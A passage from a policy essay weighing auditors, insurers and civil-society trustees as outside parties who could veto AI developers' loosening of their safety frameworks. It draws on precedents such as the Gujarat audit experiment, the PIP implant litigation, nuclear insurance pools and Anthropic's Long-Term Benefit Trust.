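Dividing the work between two firms would avoid most of this. One would decide whether to approve a proposed loosening, and the other would audit compliance with the resulting rules. The firm with the veto could use the auditor's evidence, as long as the auditor did not recommend a decision. Hiring two firms would cost more, and frontier AI may not yet have enough qualified firms to fill both roles at several developers.

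The framework could also set yes-or-no conditions in advance for some loosenings. An auditor could check, for example, that a replacement test never gave a less worrying result than the old one, without deciding how much risk is acceptable. But most changes to a danger threshold would not fit such a rule, because the dispute is about where the threshold should be.

In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders. An auditor could have established how many employees could reach the model's weights and whether the remaining controls would probably catch a thief. The outside party would still have had to decide whether the remaining danger was worth accepting, which is beyond an auditor's ordinary work.

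### Taking payment out of the company's hands

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with high potential for pollution to hire a private firm for a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as AI companies do now.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups of about equal size. One group kept the existing system. The other had new rules for two years:

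- The regulator assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could not reward a favourable report.
- A separate team repeated a sample of the auditors' pollution readings, a step called a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. When the researchers took their own measurements, they found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors chose numbers that would satisfy the regulator.

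Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters cut the most. Gujarat later adopted random assignment more widely.

The experiment gives strong evidence that auditors tell the truth more often when their clients neither choose nor pay them and someone checks their work. The researchers introduced several changes together, so the experiment does not show which mattered most. Copying only the central pool could therefore have a smaller effect. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no back-checks might do less work.

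The scheme would work less well for AI than for factory pollution. A second team can check a pollution reading by putting another instrument in the same chimney, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Two honest evaluators could disagree about how much a model helps a would-be attacker, so a disagreement would be poor evidence of dishonesty.

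The Gujarat auditors also did not decide whether to raise the pollution limit. The experiment supports central payment for the auditors who supply facts to an outside party. It seems reasonable to expect a similar benefit for the party itself, since it would no longer lose a client by refusing, but nobody has tested that.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar system for AI, in which Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Developers that joined would pay into a common fund, which would also help new audit firms enter the market. The government would oversee the auditors directly.

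The proposal responds partly to recent Supreme Court decisions that, it argues, will weaken the independence and expertise of federal agencies. It still sees government as useful for supervising private auditors. But if a president could pressure the clearinghouse, it might accredit lenient firms or send a difficult developer to a hostile one. Random assignment would make favouritism harder, as long as the agency could not change the list of candidates for each draw.

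A random draw also needs enough candidates. If three firms qualified and the six signatories of the White House accord took part, each firm would audit two developers on average, and each developer would have a one in three chance of drawing the same firm next time. Auditors would know they were likely to audit each client again, though a bad relationship would no longer cost them the fee.

Participation is also voluntary, so a developer that dislikes its auditor could leave. The clearinghouse would need to require several years' notice before a developer leaves and collect the fees in advance. Anthropic's June plan also suggests government money or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. Companies could set up such a pool before Congress acts, provided that someone else controlled the payments.

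Back-checks on framework decisions would be feasible because there are few decisions to check. Anthropic loosened its framework at least five times from April to July 2026, a rate of at least 15 a year. Checking a random fifth would mean about three cases a year. A second team would rerun the main tests, interview staff separately, and publish whether it agreed with the facts behind the decision. It would have to work quickly, before the developer replaced the models involved.

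### Breast implants and a certifier's liability

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. Many contained cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel that PIP had declared. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and a French court later convicted PIP's founder. PIP went bankrupt after the discovery, so many women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland, the German certification firm that had approved PIP's quality system.

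TÜV's role was much like that of an AI auditor today. European law required a manufacturer to hire an approved certifier to review its design documents and quality controls. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit beforehand. It never tested the implants or inspected PIP's business records, which might have shown that the company was buying too little approved silicone for the number of implants it made. TÜV said that PIP had deceived it too.

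The courts disagreed about whether TÜV had to pay:

| Year | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Commercial court, Toulon | TÜV was liable to distributors and to more than 1,600 women |
| 2015 | Court of appeal, Aix-en-Provence | TÜV was not liable |
| 2017 | EU Court of Justice | Certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act on signs of a problem |
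| 2017 | German Federal Court of Justice | TÜV did not have to compensate a woman who had sued it in Germany |
| 2018 | French Court of Cassation | The 2015 ruling could not stand, and a Paris court had to reconsider the case |
| 2020 | German Federal Court of Justice | A certifier could in principle owe patients damages, and a lower court had to reconsider a health insurer's claim |
| 2021 | Court of appeal, Paris | TÜV had been negligent and was liable to many of the women |

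Litigation continued after the Paris ruling. The European court had left the conditions for liability to national law, which helps explain why a certifier could win in one country and lose in another over much the same inspections. An outside party that judged a safety framework used worldwide could face similar uncertainty.

The case gives reason to doubt that liability alone will keep an auditor careful. TÜV had to wait more than ten years after the visits in question to learn whether it had been negligent, and by then the staff involved could no longer change anything. Women who won in 2013 lost two years later and had to keep litigating. A faster penalty, such as suspending the certifier's licence, would probably have affected its behaviour more.

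The EU court's decision also shows how much the wording of a duty matters. It allowed certifiers to do fairly little until they had grounds for suspicion, and a firm that does little is less likely to find such grounds. Lawmakers have since required surprise inspections of device makers at least once every five years. A concurrence contract should list the tests that the outside party must run and the records it must read before it agrees. That would make carelessness easier to prove and, more importantly, to avoid.

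The comparison has limits, because PIP lied about its product. If a developer presented accurate evidence for a loosening that turned out badly, and its outside party judged that evidence competently, courts should find it harder to blame the outside party. A large AI company would also usually have more money than its auditor, so victims would probably sue the company first unless the disaster had bankrupted it.

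### How firms may respond to the risk

Private firms will probably ask for a limit on their liability before they accept a veto. Some countries already cap auditors' liability. Germany, for example, limits it to €16 million for ordinary negligence in auditing a listed company. A cap can make the work insurable and keep small firms in the market. But a cap set by contract would not normally bind injured third parties, so a reliable one would need legislation.

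The liability cap should be high enough to hurt the firm it protects. A loss of €16 million might destroy a small evaluator but barely trouble a global accounting firm, so a cap linked to the firm's revenue would make more sense than a fixed sum. The Great American draft limits liability too much. Its verifiers would face almost none for negligence, so their diligence would depend on conscience, reputation and the fear of losing their licences.

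An indemnity is more worrying, because the developer promises to pay for the outside party's mistakes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission does not regard an auditor as independent if the client agrees to cover the auditor's negligence. A concurrence contract should also prohibit such agreements. Small nonprofits would still need help with legal costs, since defending even a meritless lawsuit could ruin them. Several developers could fund a pool that buys insurance for the nonprofits' legal defence and leaves the nonprofits to pay a fixed share of any damages.

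Some firms will refuse the job. Certifiers can become scarce when authorities demand more of them, as happened with medical devices in the EU. After the PIP breast implant scandal, the EU made it harder for certifiers to qualify. When the new rules took effect in 2021, only about 20 firms had approval under them, compared with more than 50 under the old ones. Manufacturers faced long queues, and lawmakers later extended the deadlines. Stricter qualification rules caused this shortage more than fear of lawsuits did, but frontier AI has fewer candidate auditors to start with and could run short sooner.

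An auditor might accept the job but avoid making decisions. It might qualify its agreement so heavily that nobody could rely on it, or keep asking for more evidence until the developer withdrew the request. The contract should therefore require a plain yes or no, with reasons, by a fixed date. If the firm missed the date, the old rule would stay in force and the case would pass to a second firm named in advance. The first firm would lose its fee for that case but keep the rest of its term, so that it had no reason to agree just to meet the deadline.

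## Insurers

Unlike an auditor, which may face a lawsuit years after wrongly agreeing to a loosening, an insurer that covers the developer's liability has promised in advance to pay victims up to a fixed limit. It therefore has its own money at stake when it judges the developer's safeguards. But developers can insure only a tiny part of the damage a catastrophe would do, and most insurers are trying to avoid AI risk rather than oversee it.

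### Turning a policy into a right of consent

The developer and the insurer would attach the current safety framework to the insurance policy. The developer would promise to keep the framework in force while the policy lasts, usually a year, and to report any loosening perhaps 30 days before it takes effect. The insurer could then respond in four ways:

- consent, leaving the cover and the price as they are
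- reprice, by raising the premium or making the developer pay more of each loss itself
- exclude, so that the policy continues but does not pay for harm resulting from the change
- cancel the policy, or decline to renew it.

The law limits some of these powers. New York, for example, restricts an insurer's right to cancel many commercial policies partway through the term, but allows cancellation after a material change that substantially increases the risk.

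Insurers already attach safety conditions to cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of cyber insurers that require customers to use multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up but did the research without its funding.

None of the four responses forbids the loosening, so the developer can still go ahead if it pays more or accepts less protection. This has some advantages over a plain veto, since a developer with a valuable and fairly safe change can pay a little more and proceed. But it also lets a rich developer proceed despite an insurer's doubts, because it can afford the higher price.

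True concurrence would require the framework itself to bar any loosening from taking effect without the insurer's written consent. Consent could still count if the insurer charged a higher premium, because it would still carry the risk, but it should not count if the insurer excluded losses from the change, because it would then lose nothing if the change caused a disaster.

### When a developer can do without cover

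An insurer's power over a client depends on how badly the client needs insurance. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a think-tank report from September 2026, describes an extreme case. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. The tankers then could not unload, and Iran's exports plummeted.

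AI developers face no such requirement. Business customers often want proof of general liability and cyber insurance, but a developer could keep those policies and drop any policy that covers catastrophes.

A developer could also insure itself. According to Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money for claims and has discussed creating a captive, which is a subsidiary that insures its parent company. A captive's managers answer to the developer, so its consent would add nothing to the developer's own. But captives often pass part of their risk to an outside reinsurer, which could hold the right of consent instead.

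A concurrence clause would therefore need to set a minimum coverage limit and rule out captive insurers. It should also keep the existing rules in force if the policy lapses, until another insurer or a body named in advance takes over.

A legal duty to insure would be harder to escape. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for compulsory liability insurance modelled on that for nuclear power. Trout proposes a narrow version that would require only the few most advanced developers to insure, and only against named catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2bn of cover and could not use a captive, an insurer owned by the developer itself. California's SB 53 does not require insurance, and compulsory cover for frontier developers is still a proposal.

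### A $300m policy and a $50bn loss

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300m of insurance cover for emerging AI risks, arranged by the broker Aon. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that the figure is disputed, but it is the best public indication of how much cover a leading developer can buy.

Suppose a loosening adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that does $50bn of damage, and that courts would hold the developer liable for all of it. On average, the loosening costs society $500m. The table shows who would pay if the disaster happened. The first developer has $131bn, which is what Anthropic has on hand according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The second is an invented smaller company.

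| Who pays | Developer with $131bn | Developer with $5bn |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $0.3bn | $0.3bn |
| Developer | $49.7bn | $5bn |
| Victims and taxpayers | Nothing | $44.7bn |

In both cases the insurer's average cost is only 1% of $300m, or $3m. It could profitably agree for an extra premium of $5m.

Now suppose the loosening is worth $100m to the developer. The smaller company would expect to pay $50m in damages plus the $5m premium, so it would go ahead, even though the expected loss to society is five times the company's gain. The richer company would expect to pay $497m in damages and would hold back if it considered only the money. The insurer's $5m premium changes neither decision.

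The insurer ignores losses above its $300m limit because it will never have to pay them. It would lose $300m whether the disaster did $1bn of damage or $50bn. A safeguard that reduced the damage from $50bn to $1bn would therefore be worth nothing to the insurer, though it would save everyone else $49bn. The insurer has some reason to care how likely a disaster is, but almost none to care how large it is.

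The insurer also doesn't count losses that the developer cannot pay. The smaller developer would be bankrupt after the first $5.3bn, so neither it nor the insurer would count the other $44.7bn. Even the richer developer might not have the money when victims needed it, because Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800bn on computing power.

Higher limits would help only partly. Trout estimates that no company can insure more than about $20bn across several policies, which would leave 60% of the $50bn uncovered. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects few to offer an AI developer much more than $500m against catastrophes. A $2bn limit would raise the insurer's average cost in the example to $20m, which is only 4% of the cost to society.

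Policy exclusions can further reduce the insurer's stake. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. An insurer that excludes attacks on power grids can agree to weaker cyber safeguards without risking having to pay for such attacks.

Many liability policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. An insurer could agree to loosen the framework in March, decline to renew in December, and owe nothing when victims sued the following year. A consent clause should therefore come with cover for later claims arising from any change the insurer approved.

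### What insurers sold in 2025 and 2026

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their policies. ISO, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three exclusions for generative AI, which Jergler (2026) describes in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The first removes bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation from general liability policies. The second removes only harms such as defamation, and the third removes injury and damage from coverage for products and finished work.

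The general liability exclusion became available in January 2026. By September, more than 60 insurers had asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI, according to CSIS, which also cites a report that regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* notes that Berkley's wording also excludes any demand that a company investigate or monitor the risks of AI.

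Insurers with permission to exclude AI may not do so. AIG says it has no current plans to use its exclusion, and a lawyer Jergler interviewed expects the extent of the change to become clear only as companies renew their policies. But an insurer that excludes AI for every customer has no reason to study any one developer's safeguards. CSIS calls this "regulating by withdrawal".

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5bn copyright settlement. The settlement resolved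 an ordinary commercial dispute, but it was five times OpenAI's reported insurance limit.

A few specialists do sell explicit AI cover, mostly to businesses that use AI, with limits of at most $25m to $50m per customer. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, also wrote a safety standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. According to Desai, AIUC and the American accountants' professional body now offer certification under this standard together with SOC 2, a common audit of technology companies' controls. Assessors repeat the certification's technical tests every quarter.

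AIUC comes closest to combining the expertise of an evaluator with the financial stake of an insurer. A certifier that sets its standard too low may gain customers and suffer little, but an insurer would also have to pay more claims. But AIUC-1 is about whether an agent is safe enough for a business to use, which is a different question from whether a model gives too much help to someone building a biological weapon. A $50m policy limit would also cover only 0.1% of a $50bn loss.

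### Setting a price without past losses

Insurers usually set prices based on similar customers' past claims. AI has a short history of claims, and they vary enormously in size. CSIS cites losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for bad advice from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5bn settlement. Insurers have no past AI catastrophe from which to estimate the losses that matter most to a safety framework.

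A loosening is even harder to price than a developer's overall risk, because the insurer has to estimate how much the change would add to that risk. For example, it would need to know how much more likely a disaster becomes if the company tests its models every six months instead of every three, and nobody has data on that. The insurer might fall back on the developer's own estimate, which would defeat the purpose of asking an outsider.

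An insurer could also base the premium on easily checked facts, such as the developer's revenue and the industries it sells to. Trout argues that such crude prices would still help, because a company that deployed more AI would pay more. But loosening the framework changes neither revenue nor customers, so the premium would stay the same. An insurer that prices this way can influence the framework only through conditions on coverage, such as requiring a particular security control.

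Insurers have covered risks with little historical data before. For hurricanes, terrorism and cyberattacks, they model how a loss would happen. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack caused about $3bn of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year. Insurers did much worse with terrorism. They had not seriously considered an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, and afterwards affordable cover disappeared until the government stepped in.

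Trout concludes that insurers price dangers fairly well once they have thought of them. This is mildly encouraging for safety frameworks, which already name the main dangers. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes that the US government ask insurers to estimate the losses from detailed AI disaster scenarios, as it already does for terrorism. An insurer with a right of consent could estimate the losses from the same scenario under the old and new frameworks and publish both estimates. These would still be guesses, but other experts could challenge them.

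### Do insurers make their clients safer?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue for using insurers as private regulators in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). Insurers can inspect clients, charge careful ones less, refuse to cover risky ones, and pay for research into prevention. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and property insurers have rated local building codes and pressed towns to enforce them.

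Michigan provides stronger evidence. The state once used a public fund to pay for cleaning up leaks from underground fuel tanks, then closed the fund and left tank owners to buy private insurance. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in 2011 that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%. Private insurers charged more for risky tanks, which gave owners a reason to replace them. But the study compared private insurance with a public fund whose charges didn't depend on risk, rather than with no insurance. The insurers also had many tanks and leaks to learn from.

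Tom Baker and Sean Griffith reached a much less favourable conclusion in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2006). They interviewed people throughout the industry that insures against shareholder lawsuits over directors' conduct, and found that insurers did almost nothing to monitor how their clients ran their companies or to help them avoid misconduct. One explanation was that managers buy this cover largely to protect themselves and do not want an insurer interfering.

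That finding seems more relevant to AI developers than the fuel tank example is. A safety framework, like a company's governance, involves judgements by senior managers that outsiders can't easily observe, and the executives who want to loosen it would also choose the insurer. However, the insurers Baker and Griffith studied had no contractual right to approve a client's decisions, whereas a consent clause would at least require the insurer to answer.

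Liability insurers can also cut their costs without making anyone safer. They pay when a client loses or settles a lawsuit, so they gain from anything that makes lawsuits harder for plaintiffs to win. Trout cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff on cyber insurers, which found that lawyers hired by insurers helped clients keep damaging information hidden. An AI insurer might similarly welcome a loosening that replaced detailed written test reports with informal briefings.

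The law would often encourage this, because courts often judge whether a company was careless by comparing it with others in its industry. If every rival has already dropped a safeguard, a developer that drops it too is less likely to lose in court. Its insurer could reasonably agree to the change even though the danger had grown. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

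### Nuclear insurance pools

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring against a rare catastrophe. Insurers would not cover the first commercial reactors, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability and created a government backstop. Insurers share the first layer of risk through a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers. The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly, and adjusts each plant's premium by an Engineering Rating Factor based on the inspections. The plant operators' own mutual insurer also considers ratings from the industry's peer-review body.

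The pool's policy covers about $500m per site. If an accident costs more, the operators of every US reactor have to contribute up to roughly $160m per reactor, for a total of around $16bn. Each operator can therefore lose money because of a competitor's accident. If six AI developers each pledged $3bn in the same way, the total would be $18bn, 60 times OpenAI's reported cover. Each developer would then share the financial risk of a rival loosening its framework, although it might also object just to slow the rival down.

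The nuclear pools suggest that insurers can become competent inspectors if they specialise and face large losses. But the pools cover only about a hundred reactors at fixed sites, under one federal regulator, the NRC, which has its own veto over weaker emergency plans. It is hard to tell how much of the industry's safety record comes from insurers' inspections and how much from the NRC.

### Lawsuits over a careless inspection

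An insurer that inspects a client's safety takes on legal risk, because injured people can sometimes sue it for a negligent inspection, as the Illinois and Georgia cases described earlier show. Such a claim is separate from the developer's policy, so the policy's $300m limit would not apply. An insurer that carelessly approved a disastrous loosening could in principle owe far more than that.

That possibility would partly correct the problem of low limits, but it would also give insurers a reason not to inspect. Standard American policies commonly state that any inspection is for the insurer's own purposes and does not guarantee that the premises are safe. A formal right of consent would make it harder for insurers to argue this, so they would probably charge for the extra risk or refuse the role.

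Some states protect insurers from lawsuits over workplace inspections. After its supreme court's 1964 decision, Illinois extended employers' protection from injured workers' lawsuits to the employers' insurers, including for safety advice. Iowa generally bars civil claims based on an insurer's inspection of a workplace. These laws would probably not stop a member of the public hurt in an AI disaster from suing an insurer.

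*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) goes further and proposes making the developer the only party liable for an AI catastrophe. Insurers could then inspect without risking liability, but they would again have nothing at stake beyond the policy limit. A consent clause would work better with a narrower protection, such as a law that shields the insurer only if it ran the tests and read the records listed in the contract before agreeing.

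### Competing for a handful of clients

Trout estimates that insurers would charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. A $300m policy would bring in $18m to $30m a year. The largest commercial insurers collect tens of billions of dollars in premiums, so losing one such client would hardly affect them. Financially, they are far more independent than an auditor that earns a tenth of its fees from one developer.

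But the same developer may also need insurance for its data centres, its directors and its staff. An insurer that refuses could lose all of that business, and in the earlier model, an insurer is more willing to agree when it would lose more by refusing. The underwriter who handles the account may depend on it even if the insurer does not. Underwriters can also win business now by charging too little for a distant risk, leaving their successors to deal with the claims.

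Competition makes insurers a weaker check on loosening. Insurers entering a new market sometimes underprice cover to win customers and gather data. If one insurer refuses a loosening, the developer's broker can look for another that will accept it. An insurer that spends $2m rerunning the developer's tests can also lose the client to a rival that skips the tests and charges less. American Nuclear Insurers avoids this problem because it has a monopoly on some of the cover that reactors must carry.

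The fixed term and the ban on dismissal suggested earlier would also help here. A contract could also bar the developer from moving its other insurance in response to a refusal, though that motive would be hard to prove. AIUC and other specialists have more of the necessary expertise than general insurers, but a frontier developer could easily become one of their biggest clients. A pool of large insurers with its own evaluators would depend less on any one developer, but the nuclear insurance pool formed only after the government pressed insurers to offer cover.

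## Civil-society trustees

Civil-society trustees are people or charities that hold a legal power over the company for a stated public purpose and have no financial stake in it. Unlike auditors and insurers, they have no customers to lose by refusing to agree. Anthropic and OpenAI each already have a body that partly fits this description, so either could create a veto by extending an existing power. But trustees often work part-time and have no laboratory, and the company's founders may have helped choose the first ones.

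### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees would elect one of five directors at first and three later, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, warned that stockholders could apparently overrule the trustees. Anthropic did not disclose the full trust agreement until October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public.

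*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the final prospectus. The trustees choose new members by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms.

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, followed in October (Kahn, 2026). The trust also recruited Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic introduced as an expert in law, governance and international affairs. Trustees hold no shares in the company, so they do not profit when its share price rises.

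| Matter | The trust's say |
|---|---|
| Four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board | Elects and can remove the directors, with an extra approval needed for one seat |
| New trustees | Chooses them |
| A Risk Report that relies heavily on the risks rivals already pose | Must approve it, as must the board |
| Outside reviewers of Risk Reports | Must approve the company's choice, since April 2026 |
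| An outside review of a Risk Report | Can require one, since April 2026 |
| A change to the safety framework | Gives an opinion |

The power over board seats is the strongest of these, because the board approves changes to the framework. But one vacancy can end the trust's majority. In early October 2026, the directors it had elected were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left the trust with only three of six directors, and the charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

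Anthropic's seven co-founders elect the other three directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker stresses in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that any change to the structure would need substantial agreement from several parties.

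The arrangement protects the trust better from outside investors than from insiders, who would be the ones asking to loosen the framework. Dario Amodei is a co-founder and, as chief executive, one of the two people who propose changes to the framework. If the trust refused a change, he could join the other founders and the employees in overruling the trust.

### What the trust would need to hold a veto

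The simplest amendment would change "in consultation with" to "with the approval of" for any revision that loosens the framework. The board could later undo that change on its own, so the rule belongs in the company's charter or the trust agreement. The founders and employees would also have to give up any power to override a refusal.

The trust would also need information earlier. Under its current policy, Anthropic briefs the trustees regularly on tests and safeguards, but normally sends them a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. To judge a proposed loosening, trustees would need the draft wording, the test results behind it and access to the staff who ran the tests. They would also need a voting rule that works when seats are vacant, because if approval always required three votes, a two-two split among four trustees would count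 as a refusal.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks who makes sure that Anthropic gets the necessary approvals before it acts, and how it would settle a disagreement among management, the board and the trust. A veto makes both questions more urgent. The trustees should be able to go to court for an order that keeps the old rule in force until they have decided.

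One conflict of interest would remain, because the trust would be judging revisions approved by directors it had chosen. Trustees might be reluctant to embarrass those directors. They can already replace directors who vote for a bad loosening, but that is a drastic response to one clause.

OpenAI's experience in November 2023 shows how hard drastic powers are to use. Its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but staff revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review found that the cause of the firing was a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety. Trustees should find it easier to stop a company from weakening one safeguard than to remove its chief executive, because doing so would probably provoke much less resistance.

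### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. It can appoint and remove every director of the company, which gives it more power than Anthropic's trust has. But it also owns 26% of the business, so it does not meet the usual standard for a trustee. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion and loosening its safety framework raised that value by 1%, the foundation's stake would gain $2.6bn. The foundation would have to spend the money on charitable work, but its directors might easily persuade themselves that the good this money could do outweighed a small added risk.

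OpenAI's undertakings to California's attorney general allow the foundation's Safety and Security Committee to require changes to safety procedures and to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. The committee could perhaps order the company to restore a dropped safeguard. But the company does not need the committee's agreement to drop one, so the committee would have to notice the change, decide to act and confront management over a decision already in force.

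Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, said of them in an interview with Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made two partial exceptions. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, is a nonvoting observer on the company's board.

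OpenAI could give a veto to foundation directors who have no vote on the company's board, such as Kolter and Christiano. Both know far more about AI than most trustees do and are further from management than their colleagues. But the foundation's 26% stake in the company would still influence them, and they owe their seats to a board made up mostly of company directors.

### How Meta changed its rules without its Oversight Board

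Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to rule on disputes about what users may post. The company put $130m into a trust in 2019 and added $150m in 2022. The trust pays the board's costs, so Meta can't simply stop the salaries after an unwelcome ruling, although the board will eventually need more money. Meta also kept some influence over the trust. The trust agreement published by the Oversight Board (2026) lists actions that need the consent of the settlor, the company that set up the trust.

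Meta treats the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts as binding, although its commitment in an amendment the board published (Oversight Board, 2023) is only that Meta and its platforms "intend to follow" them. Meta must respond to the board's recommendations on general policy, usually within 60 days, but may reject them.

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and allow more kinds of speech about subjects such as immigration and gender. It also stopped searching automatically for less serious violations. Meta made these changes without the board's agreement. The board at first welcomed a review of fact-checking, though its co-chair Helle Thorning-Schmidt saw serious problems in the new rules on hate speech. In April, when the board decided its first cases under the new rules, it criticised Meta for acting "hastily, in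 a departure from regular procedure". It made 17 recommendations, including that Meta assess the effects on human rights, but Meta did not have to restore the old rules.

The Oversight Board could overrule Meta's decision on a single post, but Meta could still rewrite the policy that applied to millions of posts. Anthropic's trust is in a similar position. Anthropic sometimes needs the trust's approval for a particular Risk Report, but the trust only gives an opinion on the framework. Under such an arrangement, a company that dislikes a binding decision can change the rule behind it.

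### Shares that exist only to veto

Some companies have given an outsider a veto over changes to their rules and no other power. Under steward-ownership, people who work in or closely with a business control it, and nobody can sell it for private gain. To keep later owners from undoing these terms, a foundation holds a share whose only function is to block changes to the parts of the charter that set them.

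Ecosia, a Berlin search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, adopted this structure in 2018. Its owners cannot sell the company or take its profits, and they need the agreement of the Purpose Foundation, a charity, to change those rules. The foundation does not run the business, and there appears to be no public record of it refusing a change. Founders who choose this structure usually want the rules to last, so the foundation may never have faced a determined attempt to remove them.

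Reuters is an older example. When the news agency sold shares to the public in 1984, it created a Founders Share, which let trustees outvote all other shareholders to protect its editorial independence. Reuters also barred any single investor from holding 15% or more of its shares. In 2007 the Canadian company Thomson offered to buy Reuters in a deal that would give the Thomson family's holding company a majority stake. The trustees agreed to waive the limit, and in return the holding company undertook to support the Reuters principles, which then applied to the whole merged business.

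An AI developer could copy the legal device. Anthropic already has shares with voting powers and no claim on profits, and the founders' 50.1% would probably supply most of the votes needed to create another such class. The charter would only need to bar the board from putting a looser safety framework into effect without the shareholder's consent, and would not have to contain the framework itself.

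However, a shareholder with a veto over Anthropic's framework would have a much harder job than the Purpose Foundation. The foundation protects a few simple rules that companies seldom try to change, and a lawyer can tell whether a proposal breaks them. The shareholder would have to rule far more often, sometimes on definitions of dangerous capabilities that only specialists can judge.

### Hiring experts of their own

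Trustees are well placed to decide how much risk the public should bear, a question auditors prefer to avoid, but they are worse placed to determine how large that risk is. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. But Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The recent appointments mostly support him. Bernanke knows how institutions fail under pressure, and Stubbs knows how to judge experimental evidence, but neither is known for testing AI models.

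People as busy as a former central banker may also not have enough time to serve as trustees. If Anthropic kept loosening its framework at its recent pace of about 15 times a year, and each request took two days to review, every trustee would spend 30 days a year on requests.

A budget would solve much of this. If the trust hired four full-time scientists at $500,000 each, including overheads, and spent $1m on computing power to rerun tests and $1m on outside specialists, it would need $4m a year. A $100m endowment could cover that indefinitely if the trust spent 4% of it annually. Anthropic expects to keep about $117bn from its share sale, according to Zinner, so the endowment would cost it less than 0.1% of the proceeds.

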